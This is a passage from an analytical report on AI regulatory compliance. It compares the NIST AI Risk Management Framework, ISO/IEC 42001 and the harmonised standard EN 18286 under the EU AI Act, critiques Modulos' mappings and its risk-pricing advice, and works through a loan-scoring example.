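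### The NIST AI RMF in four functions

NIST published its framework in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. GRC World Forums lists Schawinski as a member of the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium.

Govern covers the whole organisation. Its leaders set policies, decide how much risk to tolerate, assign responsibility and keep an inventory of AI systems. Someone must have the authority to approve the chatbot and to stop it.

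Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect. The team would record that the chatbot scores written answers, that some applicants write in a second language, and that a recruiter will review the scores. It would estimate how likely and how large each effect on applicants would be, including harms that aren't financial. It should then know enough to decide whether to build the chatbot at all.

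Under Measure, the team tests for the risks it has mapped. It might give the chatbot equally good answers in fluent and less fluent English and compare the scores. It also checks matters such as security and privacy, and documents any risk it cannot measure.

Under Manage, the organisation decides what to do with the results. It can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. It also monitors the chatbot in use, responds to complaints and incidents, and needs a way to switch the system off if it goes wrong.

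### An "engineering specification"

Modulos' *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an unsigned article of 18 April, tells European companies to read the framework as "an engineering specification" rather than a compliance document. It argues that Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system but gives little help with finding the risks, and that companies which start from the Act spend months reinventing what NIST has already published. The framework's Map function does provide some of that help. But engineers usually expect a specification to state what a product must achieve, and NIST sets no such requirements. It leaves each organisation to determine its own risk tolerance, writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and lets users pick the categories that suit them.

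Modulos advises starting with Map, because a company that writes policies before it knows what AI it has will "govern imaginary systems". NIST expects most users to begin with Map after they have put Govern in place. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the first job Modulos assigns to Map is an inventory of AI systems, including those that staff use without permission, which NIST lists under Govern. A company also needs someone with enough authority to make every department answer questions for the inventory.

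The article says the framework contains "roughly 200 specific practices". NIST's text has 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The larger number may include suggestions from a companion document, but Modulos attributes it to the framework's structure.

Several entries in the article's table, which links the AI Act to NIST's functions, are also wrong or poorly chosen.

| Duty under the AI Act | Reference in the Modulos table | What NIST covers there | A closer match |
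|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance, Article 10 | Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience | Map 2.3, on data collection and selection, which Modulos also lists |
| Technical documentation, Article 11 | Govern 1.6 | Inventory of AI systems | Measure 2.9, on explaining and documenting the model |
| Information for users, Article 13 | Manage 1.1 | Whether the system meets its purpose and should proceed | Map 2.2, on the system's limits and the use of its output |
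| Human oversight, Article 14 | Govern 3 and Manage 2 | Partly relevant: oversight roles and switching systems off | Map 3.5, on oversight processes, which Modulos omits |

Modulos also cites Article 61 of the Act for post-market monitoring, the provider's duty to track a system after sale. That duty was in Article 61 of the Commission's 2021 proposal, but in the final Act it is in Article 72, and Article 61 covers the consent of people who take part in real-world tests. Modulos warns that the table is indicative and incomplete, but a company that used it to organise its evidence would file security tests under data governance and look up the wrong article for post-market monitoring.

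NIST states on the same page that it is revising the framework, so the references may soon need checking again. Companies that link their controls to the framework's subcategories should record which version they used.

### Putting a price on risk

The April article's most distinctive advice is to express risks in money. Modulos argues that a manager can't tell from two red lights on a dashboard which problem to treat first, but can from "€4.2 million of expected annualised loss versus €180,000". Schawinski shares the interest in numbers. In September 2025 he was due to speak at a session on quantifying digital risk for company boards, and in his signed article he called for "live, quantified, auditable governance". Modulos also sells a tool for this. Its *Put a price on every AI risk you run* advertises a "Risk Agent" that estimates the yearly loss from each threat to each AI system.

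An expected yearly loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its likelihood in a year. Modulos' *Fermi Estimates for AI Risk* (2026) describes building the figure from a short chain of factors, each with a source. For example, if the customer chatbot that offers unauthorised discounts has a million conversations a year, makes a bad offer in one out of 10,000, and half of those customers insist on the offer at a cost of €3,600 each, the expected loss is €180,000. A manager can see from the calculation which assumption matters and what to check, which isn't possible with a red light. If the logs contain one bad offer in every 1,000 conversations, the expected loss is €1.8 million.

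But the single figure doesn't show how the loss arises. A company could expect to lose €4.2 million a year because it pays out €350,000 every month, or because it has a 1% chance each year of losing €420 million. If it pays out every month, it should probably fix a process. The rare loss could bankrupt it, so it might buy insurance or withdraw the system. Modulos does recommend recording a range of outcomes and the confidence in each estimate, which would show the difference.

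The two figures also aren't enough to decide which risk to treat first, even on purely financial grounds, because the company needs to know what each treatment costs and achieves. Suppose a filter costing €50,000 a year would prevent €150,000 of the smaller loss, while the only available remedy for the larger one costs €3 million a year and prevents €1.4 million. The company would gain from the filter and lose money on the remedy.

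For the AI Act, the most serious omission is that the figure does not show who bears the loss. If the recruitment chatbot marks down people who write in a second language, the company might estimate a 2% yearly chance of a €9 million legal bill, which again comes to €180,000. The applicants' own loss, which the Act is meant to prevent, counts towards the figure only if they sue. Modulos says that companies should separately assess harms that are hard to price, but it names only the monetary figure as the input for deciding what to treat first. NIST asks organisations to weigh impact and likelihood along with available resources, and it includes harm to individuals and communities in impact.

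### ISO first or NIST first

In March, Modulos recommended ISO/IEC 42001 as the best starting point. In April it wrote that teams that implement the NIST framework first tend to find the work on both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act easier, but it offered no data for this and did not explain the change of order.

Which framework a company starts with may depend on its customers. A supplier that needs a certificate for Microsoft has reason to start with ISO/IEC 42001. A European company that sells to American banks may find NIST's vocabulary more useful, since Modulos reports that most US banks using AI at scale have aligned their programmes with NIST's framework. Under either framework, the company would first find out which AI systems it has and whom they affect, and it would need the same information to classify those systems under the Act.

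## July to December 2026: the first cited standard and how Modulos maps the frameworks

EN 18286, the European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, took legal effect about four months after its vote closed. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the vote closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July and published it the same month. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, confirms that the EU had published one harmonised standard for the Act by then and that the rest were still in development.

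BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) presented the British edition on 23 July as "providing presumption of conformity", almost twelve weeks before the citation that creates the presumption. A week later, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said that "this standard changes everything" and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. That label was correct, because CEN and CENELEC had written the standard at the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) was the most careful of the July announcements, and told readers to expect the citation later in the year. A company that believed BSI's claim was probably not harmed, because the duties for high-risk systems had not started.

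### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

The draft that CEN sent out for comment in October 2025 shows how the standard works, although CEN changed the clause numbers before publication. It defines quality as the provider's fulfilment of every duty it has under the Act. In ordinary quality management, a company mostly tries to deliver what its customers ordered. Under this standard, a model for scoring loan applicants can satisfy the bank that uses it and still fail on quality if the provider has not met one of its duties under the Act.

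The provider first identifies the legal requirements for its AI systems and writes a strategy for meeting them. Its managers adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities and make sure staff have the necessary skills. The provider determines each system's life cycle stages and follows written procedures for risk, design, testing, data and product documentation. After release, it monitors the system, controls changes, checks its suppliers and reports serious incidents. The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability and an annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system could affect.

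The draft defines a "complaint" as any statement that an AI system breaks the rules or harms someone. The definition doesn't restrict who can make one, so a rejected loan applicant's letter counts even though the applicant never bought anything from the provider.

A provider that already has a quality system, such as a maker of medical devices, can add the new requirements to it, and small providers can scale the work to their size. CEN also included an annex that matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that followed Schawinski's advice in 2024 and started with the international standard can use the annex to find which of their existing work carries over.

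### Section 2 or Section 3?

Annex ZA, the table that matters legally, matches the standard's clauses to the Act. It covers Article 17(1), which lists the thirteen elements of the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up a system's technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. It marks Article 17(2) to (4) as "Not covered". Those paragraphs adjust the duty to the provider's size, let companies include the elements in a quality system that other EU law already requires, and set special rules for financial institutions.

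Annex ZA omits most of the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. A provider could have excellent procedures for testing its products and still sell one that discriminates or keeps no usable logs. The annex also omits the rest of Article 11, which covers what the technical documentation must contain.

Even the coverage of Article 17(1) is open to argument. Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 17 is in Section 3, which sets out the obligations of providers and other companies. On a literal reading, the citation of EN 18286 therefore creates a presumption only for one sentence of Article 11.

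The European Commission wrote something close to this in a recital of its revised request to the standards bodies, which describes the presumption as applying to "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15". The literal reading also fits the wording of Article 40(1), which refers to AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas a quality management system belongs to a company.

But the Commission also asked for a standard on quality management, assessed it, and cited a text whose annex names Article 17(1). That effort suggests a broader purpose than covering one sentence about paperwork. Article 17(4) also supports the broader reading, since it requires financial institutions to take the harmonised standards mentioned in Article 40 into account when they meet this duty. Lawmakers seem to have expected such standards to deal with quality management.

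Modulos adopts the broader reading without mentioning the difficulty. It tells customers that conformity with EN 18286 has given a presumption of conformity with Article 17(1) since 14 October. An authority would find it awkward to punish a provider for relying on a standard that the Commission had cited for this purpose. But a Commission decision cannot widen a presumption that the Act limits, and only a court can settle what the Act means. A careful provider would index its evidence to the thirteen elements of Article 17(1) as well as to the standard's clauses, so that it could prove compliance directly if it had to.

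### The webinar announced for 2 September

While EN 18286 was approved but not yet cited, Modulos' *AI Act Standards* (2026) announced a webinar on the subject for 2 September with Schawinski and Adam Leon Smith, who runs Trustora Digital. Unlike BSI in July, Modulos stated in the invitation that the standard "doesn't yet carry Article 40's presumption of conformity".

The two speakers planned to review the state of each standard, what Annex ZA covers and leaves out, and what companies can do where no standard exists, such as follow common specifications or work directly from the law. They also planned to show how Modulos' software handles standards and the gaps around them. The invitation was aimed especially at "anyone who's been waiting for a standard before starting". Schawinski's company was therefore still giving the advice he had given in 2024, but it now had one finished European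 text to work from.

One announced topic was when it is safe to build on a standard before it is cited. The risk was small for EN 18286 in September because its text was final, and the main uncertainty was whether the Commission would cite all of it. The citation came six weeks after the webinar date. Building on an unfinished draft is riskier because the wording can also change. A company that had labelled its evidence with the clause numbers of the October 2025 draft would have had to relabel it. That is tolerable for documents, but a change to a test method could mean repeating the test.

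### The standards still in preparation

After the missed deadlines of 2025, several CEN-CENELEC drafts moved forward in 2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft for Article 9, the first part of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity.

| Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| Risk management | CEN sent the draft to its members for comment in May 2026 |
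| Logging | Slovenia's edition of the draft has the date 1 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Slovenia's edition of the draft has the date 1 July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | In development in October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | In development in October 2026 |

Only one JTC 21 standard, EN 18286, is cited under the Act, so the committee's total output can give a misleading impression of progress. According to Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's site on quality and standards, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

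EN 18286 took about a year to go from the October 2025 draft to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027, less than seven months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. Companies with experience of similar rules had told Kilian and colleagues that they needed at least twelve months. The standards bodies could save some time by skipping the final vote, but could lose it again if the Commission finds a gap in the text.

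Engineers who want numbers will look mainly to the text on accuracy and robustness, two of the ten areas in the European Commission's request. It could help them without setting a pass mark, for example by requiring providers to report wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals separately and to say how they tested for them. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because if 3% of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is right 97% of the time but useless to a bank. Setting one acceptable error rate for loans, exam marking and job applications would be much harder, and the Joint Research Centre had already doubted in 2024 that a standard could do so for every system. EN 18286 doesn't set a rate either, because it requires a testing procedure and leaves the score to the provider. Schawinski's prediction that clear numbers were "years out" has held up so far.

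By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, but as European Parliament Research notes, the code cannot provide the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

Outsiders also still have trouble seeing who writes these texts. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, to whose office Corporate Europe Observatory had complained, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Experts such as Schawinski, who advertise their membership, would have little to lose from a public list of members.

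### How Modulos connects the frameworks

With one European standard cited and the others unfinished, a company may have to work from the Act, EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF together. Modulos sells software that splits each framework into requirements and links each requirement to one or more controls. If two frameworks require the same thing, they share the control, and the company attaches the evidence once.

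The software also separates controls for the organisation from controls for each AI system. A lender with twenty models can adopt one AI policy for all of them, but it needs test results for each model. The separation follows the Act, which applies many of its requirements system by system.

Modulos illustrates the benefit with an assistant that sorts insurance claims. A monitoring test finds that the model's behaviour has drifted too far, so the software reopens the linked control under both the AI Act and the NIST framework and alerts its owner. The team retrains the model, attaches new evidence and closes the control three days after the failure. In a spreadsheet, someone would have to remember to update both entries. But if Modulos has matched a control to the wrong article, the company will file good evidence in the wrong place every time it runs the test.

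In November 2026, Modulos had 132 controls for the Act in its library. It counted 102 of them (77%) as shared with at least one other framework, including 36 (27%) shared with EN 18286 and 17 with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. That leaves at least 49 shared controls that must match other frameworks. NIST's is presumably one of the main ones, since Modulos tells its users that part of the work is already done, but the company gives no figure for it.

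Modulos puts these numbers under the heading "Most of the Act's controls already serve another framework". Directly below, it states that the Act and ISO/IEC 42001 "share no system-level controls, so you need both", meaning that no control for an individual AI system serves both frameworks. The second statement is more useful to a customer who began with ISO/IEC 42001, as Schawinski recommended in 2024.

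That zero partly depends on how Modulos sorts its controls. ISO/IEC 42001 does require some work on individual systems, including an impact assessment and a check before release, and a company could reuse the results in its file for the Act. The overlap with EN 18286 that Naderi and colleagues found concerns the organisation, so a count of system-level controls also leaves it out.

The 77%, by contrast, can overstate the saving, because a shared control helps a company only if it uses the other framework. CEN wrote EN 18286 for the Act, and few companies would have followed it for any other reason. If the 36 controls that EN 18286 shares with the Act have no other match, a company could bring only 66 of the 132 controls, or half, from elsewhere.

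Controls also differ in how much work they take. Suppose a company needs ten controls and has already completed eight for another framework. If those eight took a day each and the remaining two take twenty days each, the company has finished 80% of its controls but 17% of the work. Modulos could also change the percentage of controls completed by splitting one control into three, without changing the workload.

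The count is an even weaker measure of legal conformity. A provider that completes 131 controls but gives nobody the means to oversee the system still breaks Article 14. Modulos also drew up the mapping itself. Its April table linking the Act to NIST's framework cited the wrong provisions in several places, so customers have reason to check the links they depend on. The Commission reviewed EN 18286, including its Annex ZA, before citing it, but it has not approved Modulos' links between controls and articles, and a match in the software creates no presumption of conformity.

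### A model that scores loan applicants

Suppose a small software company sells banks a model that estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan. Annex III, point 5(b), lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the company must meet the provider's duties from 2 December 2027. It already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and uses the NIST framework for its American customers.

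| Framework | What it contributes | What the company can reuse for the Act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI policy, roles, staff training, supplier checks and internal audits | Records of these for the quality management system, and the impact assessment as a starting point for finding risks |
| NIST AI RMF | A method for finding out whom the model could harm, testing it and responding to problems | The description of its use, test reports and monitoring results |
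| EN 18286 | Procedures for legal compliance, design, changes and incident reports | The procedures and records that Article 17(1) requires |

The team uses 20,000 past loans to compare how often the model would have rejected people in different age groups who repaid. It attaches a report of the results to a shared control. The report belongs under NIST's Measure function and also supports the company's risk management under Article 9 and its accuracy claims under Article 15.

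The report isn't enough for Article 10, on data, which also requires the company to examine where its training data came from and what is missing from them. Past loans cover only applicants a bank accepted, so nobody knows how many of the rejected ones would have repaid. If banks used to turn down most people under 25, the model has learned about young borrowers from a small, unusual group. The team has to record this gap and decide how to handle it, for instance by finding other data or limiting the model's use for that group.

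Other tasks exist only because of the Act, and the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace any of them. The company must complete the technical file in the form the Act prescribes, build in the logging and human oversight it requires, and tell the banks how to use the model and where it is unreliable. It must also judge whether the remaining risk to applicants is acceptable. Then it must carry out a conformity assessment, which for credit scoring it may do itself. After that, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the model in the EU database.

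Under Article 27, the banks that use the model must themselves assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They may draw on an impact assessment that the software company has already made, so the company can reuse that part of its ISO/IEC 42001 work to help its customers.

A bank that develops the model for its own use becomes the provider. Modulos' list for loan scoring includes a quality management system under Article 17 without qualification, but Article 17(4) treats most of that duty as fulfilled if the bank follows the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. The bank must still set up what the AI Act requires for risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents.
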